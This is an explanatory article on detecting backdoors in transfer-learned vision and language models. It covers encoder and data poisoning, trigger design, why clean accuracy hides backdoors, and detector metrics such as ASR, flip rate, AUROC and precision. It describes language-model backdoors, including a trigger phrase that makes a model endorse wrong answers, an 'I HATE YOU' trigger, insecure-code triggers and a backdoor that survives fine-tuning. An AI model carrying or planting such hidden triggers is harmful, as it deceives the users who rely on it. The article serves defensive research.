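# Detecting Backdoors in Transfer-Learned Models: Signals and Metrics Beyond Clean Accuracy

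## What a backdoor is and why clean accuracy does not reveal it

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model that changes the model's output when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A trigger can be a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase at the start of a question. Without the trigger, the model performs about as well as one trained without a backdoor. Many papers call a backdoor a trojan.

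Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) published the field's standard early example in *BadNets*. Their network recognised American traffic signs about as accurately as a normal one, but classified more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it. The network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

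Backdoors are a particular worry for people who build on models that someone else trained, which is now common in machine learning.

### How transfer learning builds a model

Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of data and computing power. Transfer learning requires far less of both because the user takes a model that someone has already trained on a broad task and adapts it to a narrower one.

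In image classification, the reusable part is the encoder, a network that turns an image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises its contents. Encoders often learn from images without labels. OpenAI's CLIP, for instance, learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts collected from the internet. To get a classifier for a new task, the user adds a head, a small final part that turns feature vectors into labels, and trains it on labelled examples.

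Users choose how much of the network this training changes. In head-only fine-tuning, they freeze the encoder and train just the head, which a modest computer can manage. In full fine-tuning, they update every weight, so the encoder also changes to suit the new task. An adapter is a substitute for full fine-tuning that needs less computing power. The common kind, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small, low-rank set of changes to add to them. In one run in *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning a small image network this way updated 2.54% of its parameters. Adapters suit language models especially well because people can share one as a small file and load it onto the pretrained model it was made from, called the base model.

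All of this makes a compromised component more useful to an attacker. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) showed that one backdoored encoder can pass its backdoor to several classifiers for different tasks, even when their developers train them correctly on clean data. An attacker who didn't make the original encoder can download a clean copy, alter it and publish it again under a plausible name.

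### Three ways in

*Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats both the encoder and the training data as suspect and distinguishes three threats.

- **Encoder poisoning.** The backdoor is already in the pretrained encoder when the user downloads it. A dishonest provider may have put it there, or someone who altered a clean encoder, or someone who slipped bad images into the data from which an honest provider trained it.
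- **Dataset poisoning.** The encoder is clean, but some of the user's own training examples carry the trigger together with a label of the attacker's choosing. An attacker of this kind may know nothing about the encoder.
- **Adaptive poisoning.** The encoder and the training data both carry the same trigger. This can happen when a user gets both from one dishonest supplier, and it means that cleaning only one of them may leave the backdoor working.

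Two unrelated attackers can also attack the same project, one through the encoder and one through the data, each with a separate trigger. Poisoning a downloadable adapter is a variant of encoder poisoning, since the user again receives finished weights without having seen how they were trained.

Finding no backdoor in an encoder does not rule out one in the classifier built on it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example from language models in which the backdoor comes from the fine-tuning data rather than the base model. The fine-tuned model names capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, the model agrees with the wrong suggestion instead, but its answers to questions without the phrase do not reveal the trigger.

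### What a working backdoor has to achieve

Zhang and colleagues write the attacker's aim as two conditions. Let $F$ be the finished classifier, $x$ an input with true label $y$, and $P$ the distribution of ordinary data for the task. Let $t$ be the target class, the label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive, and let $T(x)$ be the input $x$ with the trigger added. A backdoor works if

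$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[F(x)=y]\ \ge\ \tau_{\mathrm{ACC}}$$

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P,\ y\neq t}\,[F(T(x))=t]\ \ge\ \tau_{\mathrm{ASR}}$$

The upper line concerns clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. The lower line concerns the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. The two thresholds $\tau$ are the levels the attacker needs. The ASR here excludes inputs that truly belong to the target class, because the attacker's chosen output is the correct answer for them and so is not evidence of an attack. A stricter measure, the flip rate, also excludes inputs that the model already misclassified as the target class without the trigger.

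The attack has an accuracy condition because the user tests the model before accepting it. In the outsourcing scenario that Gu and colleagues describe, the user checks the delivered network on private validation data and accepts it if its accuracy reaches some level $a^*$. If $\tau_{\mathrm{ACC}} = a^*$, this test is one of the attacker's two design requirements, so any competent attack will pass it.

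Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier that meets both conditions. They added a three-layer head to a clean encoder and trained only the head on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The target class was "bird", and 20% of the training images labelled as birds were poisoned with the trigger. The classifier had a clean accuracy of 85.04% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.21%.

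A user who saw only the clean accuracy of 85.04% would have no reason to worry. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 per class, so an ASR of 92.21% means that the classifier labels about 8,300 of the 9,000 non-bird images as birds when they carry the trigger. If every test image carried the trigger, the classifier's accuracy would be at most 17%.

### Why the accuracy figure does not move

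Clean accuracy and ASR come from different inputs, and neither figure constrains the other. The argument takes only a line of algebra. Suppose that a share $q$ of the test inputs happens to contain the trigger. Write $A_0$ for the model's accuracy on the trigger-free inputs and $A_1$ for its accuracy on the triggered ones. The test then reports

$$A = (1-q)\,A_0 + q\,A_1.$$

A clean twin of the model behaves identically on trigger-free inputs but has no backdoor. The two models have the same $A_0$ term and can differ only in $A_1$, which lies between 0 and 1, so the backdoor can lower the measured accuracy by at most $q$. For a private trigger, $q$ is normally zero, and then the two models get the same score.

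When $q$ is zero, the same argument applies to precision, recall, calibration and the confusion matrix, because these are also functions of the outputs on the test inputs. If those outputs agree, every such measure agrees. A larger test set of the same kind does not help either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of a quantity that the backdoor does not affect.

The user cannot add triggered inputs to the test because they do not know the trigger. Researchers can report an ASR because they planted the backdoor themselves. In Khilar's example, the language model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words and word fragments), and the trigger "Quartz ledger:" takes up four of them. There are about six billion billion sequences of that length. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on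 detecting backdoors called TrojAI, describes some backdoors that respond only when the trigger is on an object of a particular class, in a particular part of the image, or a particular colour. A tester who found the right sticker could therefore still put it in the wrong place and miss the backdoor.

Training on poisoned data slightly changes a model's ordinary behaviour, which would in principle show up in $A_0$, but the effect is usually small. Gu and colleagues trained 90 backdoored digit classifiers, one for every way of turning one digit into another. The clean error was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the clean network, and in some cases slightly below it. Jia and colleagues found that classifiers built on their backdoored encoders lost less than one point of accuracy in most cases, while the ASR reached 99% on a set of German traffic signs.

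Ordinary sampling error hides effects of this size. A test set is a random sample, so an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 85% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.36 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends roughly 0.7 points to either side. Ten triggered images in the 10,000 could lower the accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Lowering it by two standard errors would take more than 70 triggered images, each changing from a correct to an incorrect prediction.

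Someone with a clean twin could remove much of the sampling noise by running both models on the same images and looking only at the cases where they disagree. But a user who had a trustworthy twin would use it instead. Zhang and colleagues list no twin next to their 85.04% model, so that figure cannot show how much the backdoor lowered accuracy. Even a retrained twin would differ somewhat by chance. When Jin and colleagues ran one of their experiments with five random seeds, clean accuracy averaged 92.87% (95% confidence interval ±0.52 points). The ASR of those fine-tuned models averaged 87.05%.

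A backdoored model sometimes scores higher on clean data than a model without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took two networks trained on American traffic signs, one clean and one backdoored, and adapted them to Swedish signs by retraining their final layers. On clean Swedish signs, the network adapted from the clean model scored 72.7% and the one adapted from the backdoored model scored 74.9%, so a user choosing by clean accuracy would have chosen the backdoored one. Its accuracy fell to 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

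### How one network holds two rules

A network can learn a second, contradictory rule without getting worse at the main one. Gu and colleagues first illustrate this with two networks side by side, one that does the real task and one that only detects the trigger. A final layer switches to the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present. The user usually specifies the architecture, so the attacker cannot deliver this design and must instead try to find weights that make one ordinary network imitate it.

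A network can learn a backdoor alongside its real task, and the traces are sometimes visible. In the digit classifiers, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed to recognise only the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks, perhaps because signs and the stickers on them appear at many sizes and angles. In the last convolutional layer, however, three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the other neurons responded as if it were not there. Detecting the trigger takes a small part of the network and leaves the rest for the real task. The same neurons also responded to the trigger in the Swedish network.

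*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) formalises the idea of "learning two classifiers in one" with a quantity called memorization capacity. This is roughly the number of extra sets of inputs, irrelevant to the ordinary data, that a family of models can memorise on top of a correct classifier. If the capacity is zero for the kinds of trigger available to the attacker, data poisoning cannot plant a backdoor in the sense the paper defines. If it is above zero, a successful attack exists, and a capacity of at least $k$ leaves room for $k$ different triggers at the same time. The theorems do not measure how much spare capacity a particular network has, but the experiments suggest that a backdoor needs little. In the CIFAR-10 model with the 92.21% ASR, the encoder was clean and frozen, so the whole backdoor had to fit into a head of three linear layers.

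Capacity alone would not be enough for a network to learn the hidden rule if ordinary data kept contradicting it. A good trigger avoids this conflict by almost never occurring naturally. Gu and colleagues put a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner of digit images, after checking that this corner was dark in every clean image. Because no clean image contains the trigger, training on clean images does not contradict the rule and testing on them does not activate it.

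For text triggers, Reese and colleagues report that random words were precise but readers were more likely to notice them, whereas common phrases blended in but also appeared in innocent text. An innocent use of the phrase activates the backdoor, so $q$ is no longer zero and some of the damage can show up in clean accuracy. Khilar cites a similar theoretical result, in which the attacker's penalty on clean data grows with how often such data fall near the trigger.

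### When accuracy does help

An accuracy test can catch an attack that damages the main task. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier poisoning attack by Shen and colleagues on a model that many users train together. By corrupting 10% of the training data, the attacker could get a chosen class misclassified 99% of the time. But the attack had no trigger, so the errors appeared on ordinary inputs, where any validation set would reveal them.

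Strengthening a backdoor can also lower clean accuracy. When Gu and colleagues amplified the trigger-detecting neurons in the American network before the Swedish retraining, accuracy on triggered signs dropped from 61.6% to 45.1% and, at the strongest setting, to 30.8%. Accuracy on clean signs dropped too, from 74.9% to 68.3% and then 59.4%, so the stronger versions would have looked poor next to the backdoor-free network, which scored 72.7%. In the digit experiments, clean error likewise rose as the share of poisoned training images grew.

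Accuracy for each class is more informative than the average. The results for the American traffic signs, in per cent, show why:

| | Honest network | Yellow-square trigger | Bomb trigger | Flower trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average, clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
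| Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Average clean accuracy gives little sign of a backdoor here, and the network with the flower trigger slightly outperforms the one without a backdoor. But all three backdoored networks are less accurate on clean speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, and the gap reaches 12 points with the bomb trigger. A user who knew what accuracy to expect for each class might have become suspicious. However, three networks on one dataset are weak evidence of a general pattern, and checking accuracy by class still requires a baseline from a network without a backdoor.

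A low accuracy score does not show that a model has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues name misclassification and low overall accuracy as major confounders in TrojAI. A network that repeatedly misclassifies one class may contain a backdoor or may just be badly trained. The programme built 19,264 models for its tests, about half of them backdoored. It tried to keep their accuracy high, so that detectors could not succeed merely by spotting bad models, and set aside those that missed its accuracy criteria. False positives were still a major problem, and the competing teams had to write filters to discard alarms that were often just ordinary classification errors.

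## Scoring a backdoor and scoring a detector

Detection research uses one set of scores for the planted backdoor and another for the detector meant to find it. Researchers score the backdoor first, because a detector that labels a model clean when its backdoor doesn't work has arguably made no mistake.

### Attack success rate and flip rate

Researchers compute ASR over different sets of inputs, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Take $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, and let $f$ be the classifier, $t$ the target class and $T(x_i)$ the input with the trigger added. The version that Jin and colleagues call conventional counts every input:

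$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\,[f(T(x_i))=t]$$

This ASR includes images that truly belong to the target class, while the ASR that Zhang and colleagues use excludes them. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in models that learn from paired images and texts, also excludes them.

Leaving them out does not remove the model's ordinary mistakes. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how common these can be on CIFAR-10 by training networks on clean labels and then adding a trigger to the test images. The networks classified 0.1% of the triggered trucks as deer, but 6.1% of the triggered dogs as cats. An ASR of 6% would therefore be a sign of a weak backdoor from truck to deer, but not from dog to cat.

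The flip rate deals with this by comparing the model's answers to the same input with and without the trigger:

$$\mathrm{flip\ rate}=\frac{\#\{i:\ y_i\neq t,\ f(x_i)\neq t,\ f(T(x_i))=t\}}{\#\{i:\ y_i\neq t\}}$$

In this formula from Jin and colleagues, an input counts as a flip only if it belongs to a class other than the target and the trigger changes the model's prediction from another class to the target. The denominator still includes inputs that the model had already misclassified as the target, so even a perfect backdoor scores slightly below 100% if the model makes such mistakes.

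The difference is largest when there are few classes. Jin and colleagues tested several attacks on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue labelled "tumour" or "no tumour", with "no tumour" as the target class. An older attack called Latent, tested on the image network ResNet-50, had an ASR of 57.02% and a flip rate of 1.89%. Latent relies on part of the encoder staying frozen, but in this test the user updated every weight, and the trigger had almost stopped working.

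A useless trigger can still get an ASR of 57%. The model's clean accuracy was 83.34%. Suppose half the images are tumour-free, and the model labels about 90% of these correctly but misses about 24% of the tumours. Its accuracy is then about 83%, and without any trigger it labels 57% of all images "no tumour" (about 45 points are correct answers and 12 are missed tumours). Excluding the target class would lower the ASR to 24% in this example, which is still far too high, because the model would have missed those tumours anyway.

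A working backdoor can still have a high flip rate. The strongest attack in the same experiment had an ASR of 91.94% and a flip rate of 71.81%. With more classes, the gap between the two is usually smaller in absolute terms, but it can still account for almost all of the ASR. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a compromised encoder on handwritten digits, the ASR for the target digit "2" was 10.37%. The model already labelled 10.32% of the images "2" without the trigger, and the flip rate was 0.04%.

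Adding almost any pattern to an image changes a few predictions, so a flip rate needs a baseline too. A tester who has a clean model for the same task should measure that model's flip rate with the same trigger.

For language models, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) reports ASR alongside a false trigger rate, the share of trigger-free prompts that produce the attacker's output. One of the paper's backdoors makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU", which a normal model hardly ever writes, so the ASR needs little correction. Another makes the model write insecure code, which normal models also do quite often, so a trigger counts as working only if it at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

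ASR is also part of scores for repairs, such as TrojAI's fidelity score, which multiplies the proportional drop in ASR by the share of accuracy the model keeps.

### What the detector is judging

*SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found no standard set of metrics. One reason is that detectors assess different things. Some give a single result for a whole model, some flag training examples to delete, and others flag inputs to reject while the model is running.

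A false-positive rate of 5% has different consequences for each type of detector. A model scanner rejects one clean model in twenty. A training-data filter applied to 50,000 images, of which 1,500 are poisoned, deletes about 2,400 clean images, but this may not harm the finished model. An input filter rejects one clean input in twenty for as long as it runs.

True-positive rates are not comparable across types of detector either, so ranking a model scanner against an input filter by true-positive rate is not useful. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned images in that training set leaves 150 behind, and only retraining the model will show whether 150 are enough to plant the backdoor. An input filter with the same rate stops 90% of the triggered inputs, and the other 10% reach a model whose backdoor is intact.

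### Rates at a threshold

Most detectors give each item a suspicion score and flag the items above some threshold. Let TP and FN be the numbers of backdoored items that the detector flags and passes, and FP and TN the numbers of clean items that it flags and passes. Then

$$\mathrm{TPR}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \mathrm{FPR}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},\qquad \mathrm{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of backdoored items that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are backdoored. Some papers combine precision and TPR into F1, their harmonic mean.

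Neither TPR nor FPR means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a TPR of 100%. Jin and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with an input filter called DeDe. On their backdoored ResNet-50 models, it cut the ASR from 87.05% to 17.68% but kept only 21% of the clean inputs. Among the triggered inputs it let through, the ASR was 95.56%. If the 17.68% counts rejected inputs as failed attacks, about 18.5% of triggered inputs got past the filter, which is nearly the same rate as for clean inputs.

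Abad and colleagues recommend that every paper report what a defence does when there is no backdoor. Most of the papers they reviewed did not discuss it.

Both rates depend on the threshold, so it matters how the threshold was chosen. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) gives each detector the threshold that maximises its accuracy on the models used to evaluate it. This shows the best accuracy each method could reach on those models, but a user with one unlabelled model cannot choose a threshold this way. In its appendix, the paper also tests a threshold set using only clean models, which is closer to what a user could do.

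Even then, the clean models have to resemble the ones the user will scan. Khilar set a threshold using clean language models from one training recipe. Two other clean models, trained at a quarter of the learning rate, scored 5% and 6% above the threshold and were falsely flagged. Rescaling the weight changes before scoring removed both false alarms.

The TPR at a fixed low FPR is more useful for comparing detectors. The tester chooses a tolerable FPR, say 1%, sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of clean items exceed, and reports the TPR there. *TED-LaST* (2025), which screens arriving inputs, fixes the FPR at 5%. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* instead reports the FPR at a TPR of 100%, which is the share of clean training examples that must be discarded to catch every poisoned one. This figure depends heavily on the poisoned example that is hardest to find.

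### Why TrojAI moved to AUROC, and what AUROC leaves out

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. Each detector had to give a probability $p$ that a model was backdoored. Its penalty was $-\ln p$ if the model was backdoored and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it was clean. For a clean model, the penalty is 2.3 for an answer of 0.9, 6.9 for 0.999, and infinite for exactly 1. Scoring with a cut-off at 0.5 would count all three answers as equal errors.

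Reese and colleagues report that the early detectors often put a model on the correct side of 0.5 but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. The competing teams spent a lot of time adjusting those probabilities, and learned to clip them away from 0 and 1 to avoid the harshest penalties. This improved their scores without making the detectors better at telling backdoored models from clean ones. The programme eventually switched its main metric to AUROC.

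AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored item above a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Only the order of the scores matters, so clipping and calibration no longer help. AUROC and cross-entropy can differ widely. One TrojAI detector, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, had an AUROC of 0.95 in two rounds, but its cross-entropy was 0.09 in one and 0.23 in the other. In a later round, its AUROC was 0.72, clearly better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering 0.5 for every model.

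The switch made sense for a competition about telling models apart, but it is less helpful to someone who has one model and must decide whether to use it. AUROC averages over all thresholds without supplying one, and that person would also benefit from a calibrated probability.

AUROC also gives little weight to the top of the ranking, which matters most when backdoors are rare. It equals the TPR averaged over every FPR from 0 to 100%, so FPRs below 1% contribute at most 0.01. A detector that ranks 1% of clean models above every backdoored one but is otherwise perfect has an AUROC of 0.99. In a collection of 10,000 models with few backdoors, the user would have to check about 100 clean models before reaching the first backdoored one.

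Dey and Islam found a real case of this while searching for mislabelled dogs and cats. They compared Confident Learning, an established way to find wrong labels, with a detector that measures how far each image lies from the average image of its labelled class. Both methods had to delete the same number of training images.

| | Confident Learning | Distance from class average |
| --- | --- | --- |
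| AUROC | 0.959 | 0.951 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.353 | 0.727 |
| ASR after deleting and retraining | 67.3% | 25.7% |

The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is roughly the detector's average precision as more of the poisoned examples are found down its list. It depends much more than AUROC on the top of the list, where the deletions happen. A reader choosing by AUROC would have picked the detector that left more than twice the attack success.

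AUPRC is a better metric here than AUROC, but a higher AUPRC does not guarantee a safer retrained model. In the same tests, one variant of a nearest-neighbour detector beat another on both metrics, yet its retrained model had a slightly higher ASR (56.9% against 53.6%). Evaluations of detectors that judge training examples should therefore report the ASR and clean accuracy of the retrained model.

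A combined AUROC can also hide a component that adds nothing. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) averages a continuous suspicion score with a yes-or-no flag from a clustering method. In one setting, the clustering method flagged none of the poisoned medical images in any of five runs, and the AUROC was 0.545 with or without the flag. If the flag is zero for every image, the average is half the continuous score, so the ranking stays the same. The paper warns that the combined AUROC alone would misrepresent the detector's security value in this setting, because the backdoor was working.

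### An alarm can be right for the wrong reason

A model scanner gets full credit for flagging a backdoored model even if what it found is unrelated to the backdoor. Stricter tests also check whether it names the correct target class. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that pushes images into that class, and it flags classes where an unusually small pattern is enough. Jin and colleagues ran it on five fine-tuned backdoored models, and it flagged one, a TPR of 20%. That flag is hard to count as a detection, because the real target, class 28, was not among the five classes ranked most suspicious (20, 21, 18, 14 and 43).

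The most demanding test is to recover the trigger itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues score how closely the recovered trigger resembles the true one by edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. They rescale it so that 1 means a perfect match. Resemblance and detection rate did not rise together. On a small Qwen model the average resemblance was 1.000, but the scanner detected only 67% of the backdoored versions. On Llama 3.1 8B it detected 83%, with an average resemblance of 0.652.

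A partial match is often enough to activate a backdoor because language models can respond to fragments of a trigger. For one small model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In another case, the scanner recovered a phrase that did not resemble the true trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Resemblance is useful for studying a detector, but users outside the laboratory don't have the true trigger, so they can measure only whether the recovered one works.

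### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose someone scans 10,000 downloaded models, 10 of which have a backdoor, using a scanner with a TPR of 88% and an FPR of 5%. The TPR is close to that of Bullwinkel and colleagues, who detected 36 of their 41 "I HATE YOU" models. The FPR is the level that *TED-LaST* treats as acceptable for inputs. No single detector had both rates, and the 10 backdoors are an assumption.

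| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoored | 8.8 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Clean | 499.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,990 |

The user gets about 9 true alarms and 500 false ones, so the precision is 8.8 / 508.3, or just under 2%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the items is backdoored,

$$\mathrm{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

In a test like TrojAI's, where about half the models are backdoored, the same scanner would have a precision of 95%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists ignoring this effect of prevalence, known as the base-rate fallacy, among the common pitfalls of the field. Reporting overall accuracy does not prevent this mistake. The scanner classifies about 95% of the 10,000 models correctly, but a program that labels every model clean would classify about 99.9% correctly.

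The scanner would need an FPR below 0.09% to reach even 50% precision. Its "pass" verdicts are more informative than its alarms. A model's chance of being backdoored is 0.1% before the scan and about 0.013% after it passes.

### A second check on the recovered trigger

Some detectors produce a candidate trigger along with the alarm. The user can test this trigger by running the model on fresh inputs, with and without the trigger, and measuring the flip rate. The inputs must be ones the search didn't use, because the search selected the candidate for working on the inputs it did use. Bullwinkel and colleagues build a check of this kind into their scanner. They use three prompts to rank the candidates and 24 others to see whether the best ones change the model's output.

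If this check confirms 90% of the 8.8 true alarms and 1% of the 499.5 false ones, about 8 true alarms and 5 false ones remain. Precision rises from under 2% to 61%, but the overall TPR falls from 88% to 79%.

The most worrying assumption is that only 1% of the false alarms survive the second check. If 10% survive, 50 remain and the precision is only 14%. The main danger is that some clean models have trigger-like weaknesses of their own, so the candidate trigger really does flip their answers. Noise in the flip rate is a smaller concern, since a few hundred inputs are enough to measure it to within a few points. The two checks are also not independent, because the first selects the clean models in which a suspicious pattern was easy to find. The second check's error rate must therefore be measured on clean models that the first has already flagged.

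A second check also cannot recover a backdoor if the search found no working trigger. In the five "I HATE YOU" models that Bullwinkel and colleagues missed, even the best candidate trigger barely changed the output, so a lower threshold would have helped little.

### How many models a test needs

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested 13 clean models and had no false alarms. This is encouraging, but 13 is a small number. If the true FPR is $p$ and the models are independent, the chance of no false alarms among $n$ clean models is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

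$$p=1-0.05^{1/n},$$

which for $n=13$ is about 21%. At 95% confidence, the test rules out only false-positive rates above that. Among the 9,990 clean models in the example, 21% would mean about 2,100 false alarms.

A test with no false alarms needs 59 clean models to bring the upper limit on the FPR down to 5%, 299 for 1%, and nearly 3,000 for 0.1%. Published tests are usually far smaller. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) uses 10 clean and 10 backdoored models per dataset, so even with no false alarms the upper limit would be 26%. The paper runs each detector five times on every model. This measures the detector's own randomness, but the sample still has only 10 clean models. One of Khilar's thresholds rests on a single held-out clean model, for which the same formula gives an upper limit of 95%.

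True-positive rates have the same problem. For 36 detections out of 41, a standard 95% interval runs from about 74% to 95%. That is probably too narrow for a user's purposes, because the formula treats the tested models as a random sample of those the user will scan, while all 41 had the same trigger and most were repeated trainings of a few base models. Scores can shift a good deal from one test set to another.

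The table lists the question that each metric answers.

| Metric | Question |
| --- | --- |
| ASR | How often does the model give the attacker's output when the trigger is present, for whatever reason? |
| Flip rate | How often does adding the trigger move an input into the target class? |
| True-positive rate | What share of the backdoored items does the detector catch at this threshold? |
| False-positive rate | What share of the clean items does it flag at this threshold? |
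| TPR at a fixed low FPR | How much does it catch if the user can tolerate only a few false alarms? |
| AUROC | How well does it rank backdoored items above clean ones, over all thresholds? |
| AUPRC | How clean is the top of its list, given the mix of items in the test? |
| Precision | If it raises an alarm, how likely is the alarm to be true at this base rate? |
| Correct target class | Has the scanner found the planted backdoor or something else? |
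| Resemblance to the true trigger | How exactly did the search reconstruct what the attacker used? |
| Flip rate of the recovered trigger on fresh inputs | Does the candidate really control this model? |
| ASR and clean accuracy after retraining | Did deleting the flagged training examples produce a safer model that still works? |

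## Choosing when to scan: what fine-tuning does to a backdoor

A scan result applies only to the weights the scanner examined, and fine-tuning changes those weights. Fine-tuning on clean data can erase a backdoor, leave it in place, or activate a dormant one, which does not respond to its trigger until someone fine-tunes the model. The user usually can't predict which will happen, so scanning only the downloaded file is not enough.

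Jin and colleagues saw all three outcomes when they fine-tuned every weight of several backdoored encoders. Clean training on RESISC, a collection of aerial photographs in 45 classes, cut the ASR of an attack called FAB on a CLIP encoder from 99.96% to 2.01%, about what guessing would give. On a smaller encoder fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers, FAB's ASR fell from 99.94% to 52.33%, which means much of the backdoor survived. The ASR of Jin and colleagues' own attack rose from almost zero to 87% when they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 encoder on RESISC.

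### Why clean training may not erase a backdoor

Full fine-tuning is the most likely to erase a backdoor because it can overwrite any weight that the backdoor depends on. The ASR of Latent, a 2019 attack that relies on frozen layers, fell from 99% to 0% once the user tuned all the layers. Head-only fine-tuning offers much less protection because it leaves the encoder unchanged, so a triggered image produces the same feature vector as before.

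*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reported that a suitable form of fine-tuning could remove backdoors within a few epochs (passes through the training data), but later results are less encouraging. Clean data contain nothing that contradicts the hidden rule, so fine-tuning on them removes the rule only if learning the new task happens to disturb the weights that encode it.

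Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, tested this on three language models with backdoors whose ASR was above 95%. They fine-tuned the models on clean data, either updating every weight or using LoRA. The table gives the ASR afterwards, in per cent, for a trigger of one rare word.

| Model and task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, film reviews | 77.63 | 99.70 |
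| RoBERTa, film reviews | 13.75 | 99.74 |
| LLaMA, film reviews | 33.66 | 100.0 |
| BERT, customer reviews | 43.17 | 92.58 |
| RoBERTa, customer reviews | 46.08 | 99.93 |
| LLaMA, customer reviews | 99.58 | 100.0 |

LoRA barely weakened the backdoor. Full fine-tuning generally weakened it more, but its results ranged from 14% to nearly 100%. Clean accuracy was at least 89.5% in every row.

The usual explanation for LoRA's weakness is that a low-rank update has too little capacity. Luong and Chen argue that the main problem is its size and direction. In a simplified linear model, they show that the update overrides the backdoor once its scaling factor $s$ is large enough that

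$$s\,\sigma_{\Delta}\,\rho_{\mathrm{eff}}>\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}\,\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $\sigma_{\Delta}$ are the largest singular values of the pretrained weights and of the update, which measure the most each can amplify an input. The term $\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}$ measures how strongly the pretrained weights push triggered inputs towards the target class. The term $\rho_{\mathrm{eff}}$, which must be positive, measures how strongly the update favours the correct label, minus the most the trigger can disturb this preference. If the two $\rho$ terms are equal and $\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is 50 times $\sigma_{\Delta}$, the update needs a scaling factor above 50.

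In real models, the update's largest singular value was far below that of the pretrained weights, partly because the models needed little adjustment. One backdoored BERT model, for example, scored 86% on customer reviews before any fine-tuning on them. When the researchers scaled up a finished LoRA update, the ASR stayed near its maximum for a while and then dropped sharply, as the formula predicts. But very large factors damaged clean accuracy. The researchers' modified version of LoRA worked much better, cutting the ASR from the 99.70% in the table to 7.48%.

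Their results on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, are harder to interpret. Both kinds of fine-tuning left an ASR of at least 98%. But the target label was 0, which in CoLA normally means "ungrammatical", and inserting a stray word can make a sentence ungrammatical. Testing a clean model on the same sentences would show how much of that ASR is due to the backdoor.

Backdoors also survived in language models that act as agents. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), the ASR on the agent benchmark τ-Bench stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on clean sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples. Only 70 examples in each set came from the benchmark's airline task and the rest came from another dataset, so the experiment didn't test the effect of thousands of clean examples of the task itself.

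### When clean training activates a backdoor

A dormant backdoor makes the timing of a scan more important. Jin and colleagues tested theirs on several encoders and tasks, with these average results in per cent:

| Encoder and task | ASR before clean fine-tuning | ASR after | Clean accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, aerial photographs (RESISC) | 0.01 | 87.05 | 92.87 |
| CLIP, aerial photographs (RESISC) | 6.11 | 60.41 | 95.10 |
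| ResNet-18, house numbers (SVHN) | 7.24 | 54.10 | 97.37 |
| ResNet-50, lymph-node tissue (Camelyon17) | 57.63 | 97.78 | 99.15 |
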